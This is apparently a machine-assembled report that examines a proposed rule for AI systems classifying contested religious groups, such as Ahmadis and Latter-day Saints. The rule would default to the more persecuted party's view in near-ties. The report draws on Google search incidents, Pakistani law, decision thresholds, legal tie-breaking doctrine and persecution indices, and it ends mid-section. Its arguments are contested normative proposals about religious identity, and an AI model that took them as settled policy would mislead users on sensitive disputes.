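# Favouring the more persecuted party when an AI system must classify a contested group

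## Contested membership and the rule that favours the persecuted party

People within a religious tradition often disagree about the criteria for belonging to it, which leaves some groups with contested membership. Ahmadis call themselves Muslims, but most Muslim authorities say they are not. Many churches refuse to count Latter-day Saints as Christians. Messianic Jews, who believe Jesus was the messiah, describe their religion as Judaism, but almost every other Jewish body disagrees. The group whose membership is in doubt is the claimant group, and those within the tradition who deny its membership are the excluding group.

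AI systems often classify contested groups, mostly for users who have not said whose criteria they want. One proposed tie-breaking rule is that when the cases for and against membership are about equally good, the system should follow the position of the more persecuted party. Whether this is a good rule depends partly on moral and political philosophy, but also on what these disputes are like in practice. The Ahmadi dispute is a useful first example because it has involved a search engine since 2020.

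### The "present caliph of Islam"

A caliph is a successor to Muhammad as leader of the Muslim community. No one has been generally recognised as caliph since the Ottoman caliphate ended in 1924. In December 2020, however, people who typed "present caliph of Islam" into Google got the name of Mirza Masroor Ahmad, who leads the Ahmadiyya Muslim Community from Britain. The text behind the result, reproduced by the English local news site This Is Lancashire, accurately described him as "current Caliph of the Messiah of the Ahmadiyya Community". The problem was that Google presented this as the answer to a question about Islam as a whole.

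Some mosques urged people to report the answer as misleading. In an Ahmadi magazine article, *Dear Muslim Ummah! Elect One Leader…If You Can…*, Malik called the answer a "simple truth" and complained that critics had got it taken down.

On 25 December 2020, Pakistan's telecom regulator served notices on Google and Wikipedia under new rules for blocking unlawful online content, according to Dawn's *PTA issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for 'disseminating sacrilegious content'* (2020). It wanted Google to remove the caliph results and to take an Ahmadi edition of the Quran off its app store. Its complaint against Wikipedia concerned caricatures of Muhammad and articles "portraying Mirza Masroor Ahmad as a Muslim". DW's *Pakistan threatens legal action against Google, Wikipedia* (2020) describes the notices as part of a wider tightening of control that had included a ban on TikTok that October.

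The regulator here conflated whether Masroor Ahmad leads all Muslims with whether he is a Muslim. The first question is about authority, and one can answer no without taking a view on the second. Many people who think Ahmadis are Muslims would have found Google's answer wrong.

Google removed the Quran app from its Pakistani store two days later. In Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content*, Amjad Mahmood Khan, a spokesman for the community, said that the caliph answer had also disappeared, and not only in Pakistan. He supplied screenshots of searches made in the United States. If so, the answer later came back, because Wikipedia's volunteer editors warned on the Ahmadiyya Caliphate information page, a notice for confused readers, that as of December 2022 the search could still bring up Masroor Ahmad's article. They blamed Google's algorithms for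 misreading an entry about the Ahmadiyya caliphate and said that they could do nothing about it. Pakistan blocked Wikipedia for several days in February 2023, until the prime minister ordered access restored. The editors attribute the block partly to the search results, though the regulator never named the pages it objected to.

Google has since added AI Overviews, machine-written summaries shown with search results. *Google's AI Search Has Struggled With One Religious Question for Years* (Irfan Ahmad, Digital Information World, 2026; reposted by a blog in May 2026) reports on dozens of searches that Ahmad made in 2025 and 2026. The query "Who is caliph of Islam" tended to produce the cautious answer that no universally recognised caliph exists and that some groups, including Ahmadis, have their own. "Present caliph of worldwide muslims" often produced a profile of Masroor Ahmad that covered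 his election in 2003 and his humanitarian campaigns. The fact that Sunni and Shia Muslims do not recognise him sometimes appeared near the end, behind a button, and was sometimes missing. Some later summaries were more cautious. Google did not answer Irfan Ahmad's requests for comment.

These tests are only suggestive. Irfan Ahmad gives no counts and presents his searches as illustrations. The differences are also hard to attribute to wording, since Google sometimes generates different overviews for the same query repeated seconds apart, as Sims points out in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*. And one of the phrases that brought up Masroor Ahmad, "current caliph of worldwide muslim community", is close to his organisation's own name. Irfan Ahmad guesses that Google's software selects whichever "caliph" has the most structured and best-linked profile. That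 would explain the pattern without supposing that anyone at Google took a theological view, but Google has not confirmed it.

Taha Yasseri, a professor of technology and society in Dublin, has said that systems built to give concise answers can produce an "illusion of consensus". That seems to describe the fault better than "mistakes", which is the word Google uses in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* when it warns that AI responses may include them. A mistake is a departure from a right answer, and the parties to a membership question disagree about what the right answer is.

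### Who the Ahmadis are, and what Pakistani law does to them

Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded the Ahmadiyya movement in British India in 1889. He claimed to be the Messiah and the Mahdi, the redeemer whom Muslims expect before the end of the world. The main dispute is over prophethood. The Quran calls Muhammad the "Seal of the Prophets", and most Muslims take this to mean that no prophet can come after him. Ahmadis accept that Muhammad is the Seal, but they read the phrase as a statement of his perfection. They hold that he was the last prophet to bring a religious law, and that a lesser prophet bound by that law could still appear. They believe their founder was one. The excluding group thinks this belief denies something a Muslim must affirm, though Ahmadis think they do affirm it.

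Pakistan's parliament declared Ahmadis non-Muslims by constitutional amendment in 1974. Ordinance XX of 1984 barred them from any public expression of the Islamic faith, according to Wikipedia's *Ahmadiyya Caliphate*, and the caliph of the time moved to London because he could no longer carry out his duties. The ordinance added two sections to the Penal Code that are still in use. Section 298-B punishes the misuse of titles and descriptions reserved for certain holy persons and places. Section 298-C punishes Ahmadis who call themselves Muslims or preach their faith. Anyone applying for a passport as a Muslim must also declare Mirza Ghulam Ahmad a false prophet. Pakistani judges have defended these measures, and their arguments bear on whether outsiders may settle theology.

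In Pakistan, the claimant group commits an offence by stating its side of the dispute. An AI system that weighed the two positions by how often they appear in Pakistani sources would underweight the claimant group's position, because the criminal law has already made it less common there.

About 500,000 Ahmadis live in Pakistan, according to a figure from their leadership that The Truth International reported in 2024. The most detailed account of their recent treatment is *The Ahmadiyya Community in Pakistan* (2026), by the National Commission for Human Rights, a Pakistani state body. It covers September 2023 to December 2025. In Punjab, where most of the incidents took place, police supervised night-time demolitions of minarets, and police or municipal staff helped to destroy dozens of gravestones. Police opened criminal cases over Friday prayers and Eid rituals. When police refused to open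 a case, complainants often got a court to order it. Schools expelled Ahmadi children or turned them away. The Commission recorded targeted shootings in Bahawalpur, Mandi Bahauddin, Gujrat and Rawalpindi during 2024. Clerics or activists usually agitated first, and officials then acted against the Ahmadis to keep the peace. Many of the agitators were linked to a religious organisation that the government has since banned.

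The Commission relied partly on monthly reports from the community itself, so its account is not wholly independent. But it is a state body criticising the state's own officials, so it had little reason to exaggerate, and it also recorded favourable evidence. Police dispersed hostile crowds in some places and registered serious charges after mob violence in 2025, and the Commission had no reports of incidents in the last months of that year. USCIRF's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), from the United States government's advisory commission on religious freedom, finds that mob violence against Ahmadis and Christians increased in 2025 as a whole. An increase over the year and a lack of reported incidents in its last months can both be true.

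Any lull in attacks on Ahmadis had ended by September 2026. IANS's *Pakistan: Ahmadiyya community condemns growing attacks in Punjab province*, an Indian agency report that relays Pakistani and Ahmadi sources, describes the killing of Mirza Safdar Mahmood, a 65-year-old local Ahmadi leader who was on his way to worship. On 19 September gunmen wounded a father and son in Sargodha, and two days later a man with a knife seriously injured another Ahmadi near Faisalabad. Earlier that month, United Nations human rights experts had called on Pakistan to end a "pattern of impunity" and alleged "tacit official complicity" in the attacks, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *UN Human Rights Experts Ask Pakistan To End Violence On Ahmadiyya Community*. The Tribune's *Pakistan must break pattern of impunity* includes another passage from the statement, in which the experts say the discrimination now reaches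 into Ahmadis' homes.

The American commission writes of "Ahmadiyya Muslims", while the Pakistani one writes of Ahmadis and their "places of worship". A Pakistani body that called those buildings mosques would be using a word that Section 298-B denies to Ahmadis. Neither commission set out to rule on whether Ahmadis are Muslims, but it is hard to write about the subject without leaning one way.

### Four places where an AI system classifies a group

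An AI system is in the same position as those drafters, most obviously when a user asks a chatbot, "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" That question raises the dispute openly, but others presuppose an answer to it. If a user asks for the first Muslim to win a Nobel prize in science and the chatbot names the physicist Abdus Salam, who was an Ahmadi, it has classified Ahmadis as Muslims without mentioning the dispute. A written reply usually has room for an attributed answer, which reports who holds which view without endorsing any of them.

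A dataset label leaves no such room. Sorting survey respondents or biographies by religion may be a forced choice, a task that permits only one label per person. Pakistan's electoral rolls are a real example, though they don't involve AI. The state keeps Ahmadi voters on a separate list, which requires it to identify them by belief, and the Commission warns that this affects both their political participation and their safety. A model trained on such records would learn the state's classification even if nobody asked it to classify anyone. The example also shows that a label can endanger people whichever way it classifies them, because it makes them easy to find.

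Content moderation is a third setting where the membership question arises. The Pakistani regulator classified the claim that Masroor Ahmad is a Muslim as "sacrilegious content". The day before it wrote to Google and Wikipedia, it sent a notice to two American Ahmadis about their website, trueislam.com. It said Ahmadis may not represent themselves as Muslims and threatened a fine of 500 million rupees, then about $3.1 million. In 2021 it targeted 24 more Ahmadiyya websites and eventually blocked them all within Pakistan. A classifier trained to apply the regulator's category would have to flag an Ahmadi's ordinary description of himself as a Muslim. One trained on a broad hate-speech policy might flag the statement that Ahmadis are not Muslims, which for many Sunni scholars is plain doctrine. Either way, the definition of the category already includes an answer to the membership question.

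An AI system must also choose who speaks for a tradition. When someone asks what Muslims believe about prophets, the system has to draw on some texts and pass over others, and if it draws on none by Ahmadis, it has treated them as outsiders. The caliph results erred in the other direction. Ahmadis have one leader with a title, a date of election and a well-kept encyclopedia entry, whereas Sunni Islam has no equivalent figure, so a small, organised group stood in for a large, dispersed one. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney who also commented for Irfan Ahmad's article, noted how heavily AI developers rely on Wikipedia, which is very large and free to reuse. Anyone who tries to correct the answer must also choose whom to ask. *Clarification Request Regarding Current Caliph/Leader Of The Muslim World* (Ahmad, 2026), apparently by the same reporter, requests a neutral model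 paragraph about the caliphate. He posted it on a forum named after Javed Ahmad Ghamidi, a Pakistani Muslim scholar.

### The rule as a procedure

Set out in steps, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Detect a tie. The system, or the people who design it, compare the reasons for and against membership. A tie is a dispute in which these are so close that they do not decide the answer. Since exact equality would be rare, the designers have to fix a tie band, a range around the decision threshold within which a case counts as tied. Outside the band the better-supported answer stands and persecution has no bearing on it.
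2. Compare vulnerability. This means exposure to serious harm that a group has little power to avoid. The rule looks at one form of it, persecution, and compares the claimant group with the excluding group.
3. Adopt the position that the more persecuted party takes on the membership question.
4. Output that position as the default, which is what the system says or does when neither the user nor the setting specifies a standpoint.

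The last step limits the rule a good deal. If someone asks how Pakistani law classifies Ahmadis, the system should answer that it classifies them as non-Muslims, and a study aid built for a Sunni seminary already has a standpoint. The rule covers the remaining cases, where a question or a data column doesn't specify whose classification to use.

If the Ahmadi dispute is treated as a tie for illustration, the second step is to decide which party is more persecuted, and within Pakistan the record above makes that easy. The Ahmadis say they are Muslims, so the default is to count them as Muslims. This default does not extend to the claim that Masroor Ahmad leads Muslims everywhere, because that is a claim to authority over other people, most of whom reject it. A system could apply the rule faithfully and still reply that Islam has no generally recognised caliph today. The rule would not have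 produced Google's answer, even though that answer happened to please the more persecuted party.

A critic could say that the dispute is nowhere near a tie, because the great majority of Muslim authorities are on one side. A defender could reply that counting authorities assumes the excluding group's criterion for membership, which is itself in dispute.

The rule favours inclusion in the Ahmadi case, but it can also favour exclusion, because the third step defaults to the more persecuted party's position and that party may want to keep the other out. Messianic Judaism could be such a case. If the dispute were tied, and Jews who reject the Messianic claim turned out to be the more persecuted party, the default would be that Messianic Jews do not practise Judaism. People who support the rule because it sounds welcoming might not support it in that case.

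The rule has no single author, as far as the literature shows. This report combines the argument in ethics that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, John Rawls's theory of justice, legal writing on whether judges may decide religious questions, psychological research on victimhood, and work on how language models handle disagreement. Most of these writers did not have AI defaults in mind, and some might well reject this use of their work. The objections are that the rule rewards claims of victimhood, that it lets outsiders settle theology, and that vulnerability is hard to measure.

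## When a membership dispute counts as a tie

The rule applies only to ties. If one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other, a dispute is not a tie just because the reasons on each side are equally strong.

### The threshold and the band around it

Let p be the strength of the case for membership on a scale from 0 to 1, and for now read it as the probability that the group belongs. A system that has to choose one label can make two mistakes. It can exclude a group that belongs, at a cost E, or include a group that does not, at a cost I. Excluding is a mistake only if the group belongs, so its expected cost is p × E. The expected cost of including is (1 − p) × I. Including is therefore the better choice when

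pE > (1 − p)I, which rearranges to p > I / (I + E).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. It is one half if the mistakes are equally bad, and lower the worse it is to exclude wrongly.

Suppose wrongful exclusion does 3 units of harm and wrongful inclusion does 2. Then t is 0.4. At p = 0.5 the evidence is even, but inclusion is clearly better because its expected harm is 1, compared with 1.5 for exclusion. The options tie at p = 0.4, where each has an expected harm of 1.2.

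The tie band extends a distance d on either side of t, so with t = 0.4 and d = 0.05 it runs from 0.35 to 0.45. The system excludes a group at 0.3 and includes one at 0.5, whichever party is more persecuted. At 0.42 it follows the more persecuted party. If that party is the excluding group, the system excludes, even though including would have had an expected loss 0.1 units lower.

The two expected losses differ by (I + E) × |p − t|, so inside the band the preference adds at most (I + E) × d to the expected loss, which here is 0.25 units. Designers can therefore choose d by deciding how much extra expected loss they would accept for the sake of the preference and dividing it by I + E. The more serious the two mistakes are, the narrower the band should be.

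The tie-breaker shifts the threshold slightly, lowering it to 0.35 when the claimant group is the more persecuted party and raising it to 0.45 when the excluding group is. People who lose at 0.34 will argue that they should have scored 0.36, and changing d would only move the cutoff at which such disputes arise.

Two things can go wrong when designers set the numbers. If they have already raised E because exclusion does more harm to people who are badly off, persecution has already lowered the threshold, and applying the tie-breaker counts it twice. They may also widen the band because they don't trust their estimates of p. A wide band reflects their uncertainty, but it means they use persecution to decide cases that better research would have settled.

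### What p measures when the facts are agreed

A probability must be attached to a claim that is either true or false. For example, a veteran's illness either began in the service or did not, even if nobody can now find out. In membership disputes, the two sides often agree on the facts but apply different criteria. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints accepts the Book of Mormon as scripture alongside the Bible. Its members and critics could agree on everything the church teaches and still disagree about whether it is Christian.

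If the criterion is the creed, Latter-day Saints are probably not Christian. Most churches follow the Nicene Creed, which describes the Father and the Son as one in substance. Latter-day Saints believe that they are separate, physical beings. The Tablet, a Catholic newspaper in Brooklyn, lists this among several central tenets that other Christian traditions don't share. In The Alabama Baptist's *Mormonism gaining ground as ‘Christian religion’*, Robert Bowman, a Southern Baptist writer on Mormonism, denied that it is a "valid, authentic, faithful expression of the Christian faith". A movement could fail to meet that high standard and still be Christian in the historian's sense of the word.

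Self-description leads to the opposite answer. In a late 2011 Pew Research Center survey of more than 1,000 Mormons, about 97% called Mormonism a Christian religion, according to Live Science's *Perceptions of Mormonism in the US (Infographic)*.

The historical evidence is less clear. The movement grew out of American Protestantism and its members read the same Bible, which favours inclusion. But Latter-day Saints also teach that the early church fell away from the truth and that Smith restored it, so by their own account there is a break between them and the churches around them. Descent can't be sufficient in any case, since Christianity descends from Judaism and few people conclude that Christians are Jews.

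Whether the public recognises Mormonism as Christian depends on which group's opinion is counted. *Mormonism Not a Christian Religion* (Heimlich, 2007) reports that in a Pew poll of August 2007, 52% of Americans said that Mormonism is a Christian religion and 31% said that it is not. Among White mainline Protestants, 62% said yes. Among White evangelicals, 45% said no and 40% said yes, and the share saying no rose to 52% among those who attended services at least weekly. Pew Research Center's *Glenn Beck, Christians and Mormons* uses data from the same year to show that Protestants as a whole said yes by 49% to 34%, and states that it would be incorrect to say that most Christians reject the claim. Among Mormons, 68% thought that Americans did not see their religion as part of mainstream society (Pew Research Center, 2012), though being mainstream is a separate matter from being Christian.

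Baptist Press noted that the 2007 poll of 3,002 adults counted people as evangelicals if they said they were, but many of these evangelicals did not accept Mormons' self-description.

Pew generally accepts people's own description of their religion. "We take them at their word," a Pew researcher named Smith told Baptist News Global, while granting that narrower and wider definitions of a Catholic, for instance, are also valid. The choice of definition can greatly change a statistic. Axios' *Pew* (2025) reports that Pew found 63% of people in Utah identify as Christian, a figure that includes the 50% who are Latter-day Saints. Under the creed criterion, only about 13% would count as Christian.

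Once someone fixes a criterion, there is little uncertainty about whether the Latter-day Saints meet it. One can instead give each criterion a weight and set p to the weighted average of the scores, as the table does with made-up numbers.

| Criterion | Score for membership | Equal weights | Creed counts for half | Creed counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 0.1 | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Self-description | 1.0 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
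| History | 0.7 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Public recognition | 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| **Resulting p** | | **0.575** | **0.43** | **0.29** |

With the threshold at 0.4 and the tie band from 0.35 to 0.45, Latter-day Saints count as Christians outright if all the criteria have equal weight. If the creed counts for half, the result is a tie, and if it counts for 70%, they don't count as Christians. The facts about the church are the same in each column. Only the weight given to the creed changes, and the parties disagree about that weight.

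p can still be useful, because a designer could defend one set of weights as better suited to a purpose. A demographer, for example, has good reason to favour self-description, and a seminary the creed. But p then measures the strength of an argument about how to use a word, and E and I measure how bad it is to give the answer that the better reasons oppose. A system that reported p = 0.43 as though it had discovered a probability would be hiding the weights, which almost entirely determine whether there is a tie.

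### Parity and the small-improvement test

Even if everyone agreed on which criteria matter, the reasons on the two sides may not be the sort of thing that can be exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good, a fourth relation she calls parity. Part of her case is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz had earlier used to argue that some options can't be compared at all. Applied to the Latter-day Saints, the argument goes as follows.

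1. Suppose the reasons for and against counting Latter-day Saints as Christians are exactly equal.
2. Then any further reason for counting them, however slight, makes the case for membership the stronger one.
3. In 1982 the church gave the Book of Mormon the subtitle "Another Testament of Jesus Christ", which is a slight further reason.
4. Someone who thought the question open before 1982 could reasonably think it just as open afterwards.
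5. So the reasons were not exactly equal.

The fourth step is the questionable one. Our observer may be unable to weigh the reasons precisely, and so would not notice a small addition whether the sides were equal or one was already ahead. Chang answers this worry with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would still not taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so it is hard to say that she has missed the correct ranking. Membership disputes fall between these two cases. The facts are mostly public, so ignorance is a poor explanation, but nobody has the authority over the word "Christian" that a drinker has over her own taste.

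John Broome has proposed that in such cases it is merely vague which option is better. Chang disagrees. For the rule, whether the trouble is parity or vagueness matters less than whether it is ignorance, because more research might remove ignorance. If the trouble is parity or vagueness, no amount of research will produce an exact tie or a winner.

This is a problem for the simplest kind of tie-breaker, which only breaks exact ties. It has to be weaker than every ordinary reason, or it would sometimes outweigh one. But if an ordinary reason, such as the new subtitle, leaves the question open, a weaker one can't settle it. On this reading, the rule would hardly ever apply, and it couldn't decide between sides that are on a par.

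A defender of the rule could say that persecution is a weighty reason. It could then settle the matter, but it is hard to see why it should count only in close cases. It would also be a strange reason for membership, since being persecuted does not make anyone's beliefs more Christian. Alternatively, a defender could treat the rule as a procedure for choosing an output when the reasons about membership don't settle the question and the system must still give an answer. This seems to me the better reading of the proposal, but the output is then no longer a finding about who is a Christian, and a system that presented it as one would mislead its users. On Chang's view, people facing options on a par may commit themselves to one of them, so a designer could adopt the rule. But another designer could equally adopt self-description, so the preference for the persecuted needs its own justification.

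A tie band handles small improvements fairly well. A group that moves from 0.40 to 0.41 remains tied, as the argument requires. A trivial change can break the tie only near the band's edges.

### How close the law requires the sides to be

Courts have dealt with rules of this kind for decades, and they too have stopped requiring an exact tie. Under a US federal statute, 38 U.S.C. 5107(b), the Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran claiming disability benefits the benefit of the doubt on any material issue where there is "an approximate balance of positive and negative evidence". In 2021 an appeals court held that this means evidence that is "nearly equal", as the Fed Circuit Blog's *Lynch v. McDonough* records. The court also dropped earlier language under which a claim failed once the preponderance of the evidence was against it. That language left little room for a band of near-ties,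 because even a very slight lead for the other side is a preponderance.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs decides whether evidence is balanced. The department first weighs each item, then asks whether the two sides as a whole are approximately balanced. If they are not, the more persuasive side wins and the benefit of the doubt does not apply. Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, claimed that his service had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found that he did not have it, and a fourth thought that he did but that others might disagree. The department's appeals board found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and noted that the doctor who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not balanced.

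The board weighed the opinions instead of counting them, and an AI system applying such a rule would have to do the same. A dispute can still be a tie when most authorities favour one side, and vocal disagreement between two groups is not enough to make it one.

A British case shows what can happen when too many candidates are treated as tied. Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group, but only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the person passed over. In its 2017 recruitment round, Cheshire Police interviewed 182 applicants for the post of constable, passed 127 of them and deemed all 127 equal. It then gave places first to women and to ethnic-minority, gay and disabled candidates. The force rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had interviewed well, and he sued. In the Employment Tribunals'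 *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, decided in February 2019, the panel did not believe that 127 people could be equally suitable. The interviewers had recorded detailed evidence about each candidate, which the force had ignored. The force also filled the remaining places by ranking the other candidates on their earlier assessment scores, so it cannot have thought them equal.

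An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. A dataset might record only whether a group's membership is disputed. If the system treats every disputed case as a tie, it does what Cheshire did and pools groups with very different cases. In an example from the government guidance quoted in the judgment, candidates who score 71% and 91% both pass a test with a 70% pass mark, but they are not of equal merit.

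The system also has to compare the two sides' claims before it can call them tied. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process was unlawful* reports a later case in which Thames Valley Police gave a detective inspector's job to a minority ethnic sergeant without letting anyone else apply. Three white officers won their claims. An AI system would be doing the equivalent if it looked up which party is more persecuted before examining the membership question, and then called the question a tie.

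In 2000, the European Court of Justice ruled on a wide tie band in *Katarina Abrahamsson and Leif Anderson v Elisabet Fogelqvist*. Swedish law gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex unless the gap in merit was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The Court held that European law did not allow this, as XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* explains. But Advocate General Saggio, who advised the Court in the case, had called a requirement of absolute equality between candidates a fiction. Together, the ruling and his remark leave room for a tie band only if it is narrow.

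### What can override the preference

In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), the European Court of Justice ruled against a Bremen law that favoured women over equally qualified men. Two employees of the city's parks department wanted the same promotion, and a conciliation board found them equally qualified. The law automatically gave the job to the woman because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court ruled that guaranteeing "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond equal opportunity.

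Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice allowed a very similar rule for promoting teachers. This rule differed by including a saving clause, so women had priority unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court required an objective assessment of every candidate and said that reasons for overriding this priority must not themselves discriminate against women.

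The German law treated two candidates as tied if they were equal in suitability, competence and professional performance. The man could still have reasons in his favour that this short list left out, and the saving clause allowed them to count. An AI rule would need a similar clause because any weighted score leaves things out. If a claimant group's own governing body decided that the group no longer wished to count as part of the tradition, it would be absurd for a system to keep including it because of an old score, however badly the group had suffered.

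The Court also justified having a preference by saying that equally qualified men and women don't have equal chances, because employers tend to promote men out of prejudice about women's roles. The preference corrects for that bias. Pakistani sources similarly understate the Ahmadis' side of the dispute, which is a reason to correct for the missing sources when measuring p. Once the designers have done that, this argument gives no further support for favouring the Ahmadis in the ties that remain.

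Section 159 also bars an employer from having a policy of treating the favoured group better, a limit that is harder for an AI rule to copy. The Employment Tribunals found that Cheshire had such a policy in effect, and a software default is itself a policy. The official guidance does allow an employer to have a routine policy of being prepared to use the tie-breaker where appropriate. The nearest AI equivalent would be for designers to approve each group's default separately and record their reasons, instead of computing it from a persecution score. Under the guidance, a preference that continues indefinitely without review may stop being proportionate. Levels of persecution change, so an AI default would also need a review date.

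These rules differ in strictness, I suspect because they burden different parties. In a veteran's claim nobody argues the other side, and the Treasury pays. In an employment case a named person loses a job, and the courts insist on individual assessment and proportionality. A membership default also harms the excluding group, by publicly implying that their account of their own religion is wrong, so the stricter employment cases are the better model.

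### Who checks the finding, and what kind of doubt it concerns

Under a tie-breaking rule, whoever decides that there is a tie has most of the power. Bufkin's case was about who makes that decision. By seven votes to two, the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether evidence is in approximate balance is mainly a factual question, so the veterans' court should overturn the department's finding only for clear error. Justice Thomas's majority opinion reasoned that such findings depend on the details of one person's record and are unlikely to guide later cases. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that "approximate balance" is a legal standard, and that judges should apply it afresh and build up precedent about what it means.

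Whoever was right about veterans, the dissent's approach suits membership disputes better. These disputes are relatively few and recur, and one decision about the Latter-day Saints would affect every user who asks. Each finding would guide later ones, whether or not the designers wanted it to. Someone other than the team that set the weights should be able to examine and reverse each finding.

Another kind of legal rule resolves doubts about what words mean. The Regulatory Review's *Will Ignoring the Pro-Veteran Canon Make It Go Away?* distinguishes the benefit of the doubt, which applies to evidence, from the pro-veteran canon, which applies to reading statutes. Under the canon, as the dissent in Bufkin's case quotes it, "interpretive doubt is to be resolved in the veteran's favor." American courts have a similar canon for Native American tribes. In *Montana v. Blackfeet Tribe* (1985), the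 Supreme Court said that judges should interpret ambiguous provisions to the tribes' benefit, and held that Montana could not tax the tribe's oil and gas royalties.

The canons seem the closer analogy, since "Is Mormonism Christian?" is largely a question about what a word covers. They apply when a text is still ambiguous after ordinary interpretation, so the two sides don't have to be equally strong. They also yield easily to other evidence. In *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001), the Court declined to use the canon to exempt tribes from gambling taxes because other evidence of what Congress meant was stronger.

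But the canon for tribes rests on the United States' special obligations to them, and the canon for veterans rests on what the country owes them for their service. An AI developer has no comparable obligation to Latter-day Saints or Ahmadis. Under both canons, as under the benefit-of-the-doubt rule, the beneficiary is also set in advance, so a judge who finds a statute ambiguous does not have to work out whether the tribe or the state of Montana has suffered more. The proposed rule would require an AI system to make that comparison every time.

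## Deciding which party is more vulnerable

Several organisations publish figures on religious persecution, which a developer applying the rule would naturally consult. None of these organisations set out to compare the two sides of a membership dispute, and most of their figures can't be used for that.

### What the persecution indices count

The most widely used scores come from Pew Research Center's *More Countries Had Elevated Levels of Social Hostilities Involving Religion in 2023*, published in 2026, which gives each of 198 countries and territories two scores from 0 to 10. The Government Restrictions Index covers what officials do, such as banning worship or favouring one religion with public money. It has 20 indicators worth up to one point each, and Pew divides their sum by 2. The Social Hostilities Index covers what private people and groups do, from vandalism to terrorism. It has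 13 indicators, and Pew divides their sum by 1.3.

Two coders work through 19 sources for each country, including constitutions, US State Department reports and the publications of human rights groups, without seeing each other's answers. An analyst then compares the answers and settles any differences. Pew calls a country's restrictions "very high" if its score would have put it in the top 5% in 2007.

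The scores describe countries, so they don't show who was harmed. Pew Research Center raised Bangladesh's social hostilities score from 6.1 to 7.8 for 2023, partly because that March a crowd of hundreds attacked a gathering of Ahmadis, who are a claimant group. It raised Israel's from 7.1 to 8.4, largely because of the Hamas attack of 7 October, in which most of the victims were Jews, the excluding group in the Messianic dispute.

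Pew Research Center also counts the countries where each religious group was harassed. In 2023 there were 165 for Christians, 143 for Muslims and 98 for Jews. Pew warns against using these figures to decide which group is most persecuted, because a single incident is enough for a country to count and the figures ignore severity. In the Ahmadi case, Pew calls the victims in Bangladesh "Ahmadi Muslims", so an attack by Sunnis on Ahmadis presumably counts as harassment of Muslims. The figure for Muslims would then cover both parties, and anyone who used it to decide whether Ahmadis are Muslims would be relying on data that already classified them as Muslims.

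The Religion and State Project at Bar-Ilan University in Israel comes closer to providing the data the rule requires, because it also scores individual minorities. Its first minorities dataset recorded 24 types of government discrimination against 595 minorities in 175 countries for each year from 1990 to 2002, according to its *Religion and State-Minorities (RASM) Dataset Codebook*. The project's director, Jonathan Fox, has since covered 771 minorities in 183 countries, according to the Religious Freedom Institute's *RFI FORIS Scholar Discusses New Book on Government Discrimination Against Religious Minorities*. Later versions also include discrimination by society. *New Data and Measures on Societal Discrimination and Religious Minorities*, by Fox, Finke and Mataic, introduced measures of what other people do to minorities and what minorities do to other religious groups. The newest round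 runs to 2023 and records 34 kinds of societal discrimination, according to the International Institute for Religious Freedom.

With this data, a developer could compare two minorities in the same country if both were large enough to appear. But on the measure of government discrimination, a majority scores zero by definition, even where the state controls everyone's worship. *Governmental discrimination against religious minorities in sub Saharan Africa 1990 2023* (2026) quotes Fox's definition, which covers restrictions on minorities "which are not placed on the majority religion". Turkmenistan's Sunni majority lives under a government that Pew scores at 6.5, but on Fox's definition it suffers no discrimination. The excluding group is often the majority, so this measure would tend to favour the claimant group before anyone had looked at the evidence.

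Data on individual minorities can still correct false impressions. Fox's *Religious Discrimination in Christian-Majority Democracies from 1990 to 2014* compared 307 minorities in 67 countries and found less discrimination in developing countries than in Western democracies, the opposite of what most people would expect.

The World Watch List, published by the Christian charity Open Doors, ranks the 50 countries where Christians face the most persecution. *WWL 2026 Compilation of all main documents* (Open Doors, 2026) defines persecution as "any hostility experienced as a result of one's identification with Christ", which includes hostile attitudes and words. Open Doors says that its partners in each country fill in questionnaires, outside experts check them, and the International Institute for Religious Freedom audits the results. A country can score up to 16.7 points for violence and the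 same for pressure in each of five areas of life, for a total of about 100. The number of Christians killed in Nigeria can change by a thousand or more between years, but the country's violence score has been at the maximum for eight years running because the scale does not register differences above that ceiling.

Pakistan ranks eighth in Open Doors' *World Watch List 2026 Situation of Religious Freedom for Christians Pakistan* (2025), and its six scores add up to about 87. The ranking doesn't help with the Ahmadi dispute, because neither party is Christian. Thomas Schirrmacher defends the List in Christian Daily's *Answering six World Watch List critiques and a way forward* but accepts that it covers only Christians. Bonn Profiles' *Schirrmacher responds to media criticism of Open Doors’ World Watch List* (2026) notes that he is president of the institute whose researchers review the List,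 so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

Someone must decide who counts as a Christian before the List can be applied to disputes within Christianity, where it might seem more useful. Buchholz (2021) argues in *Global categories and local realities* that the List's account of churches in China depends on "one-fits-all" categories drawn from Western history. In the dispute over Latter-day Saints, whoever draws the categories also decides whether an attack on a Latter-day Saint is an attack on a Christian.

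### Ahmadis and Sunni Muslims in three places

No index compares Ahmadis with Sunnis, so a developer would have to build the comparison from several sources. Sunnis are the largest group of Muslims that excludes Ahmadis, though not the only one.

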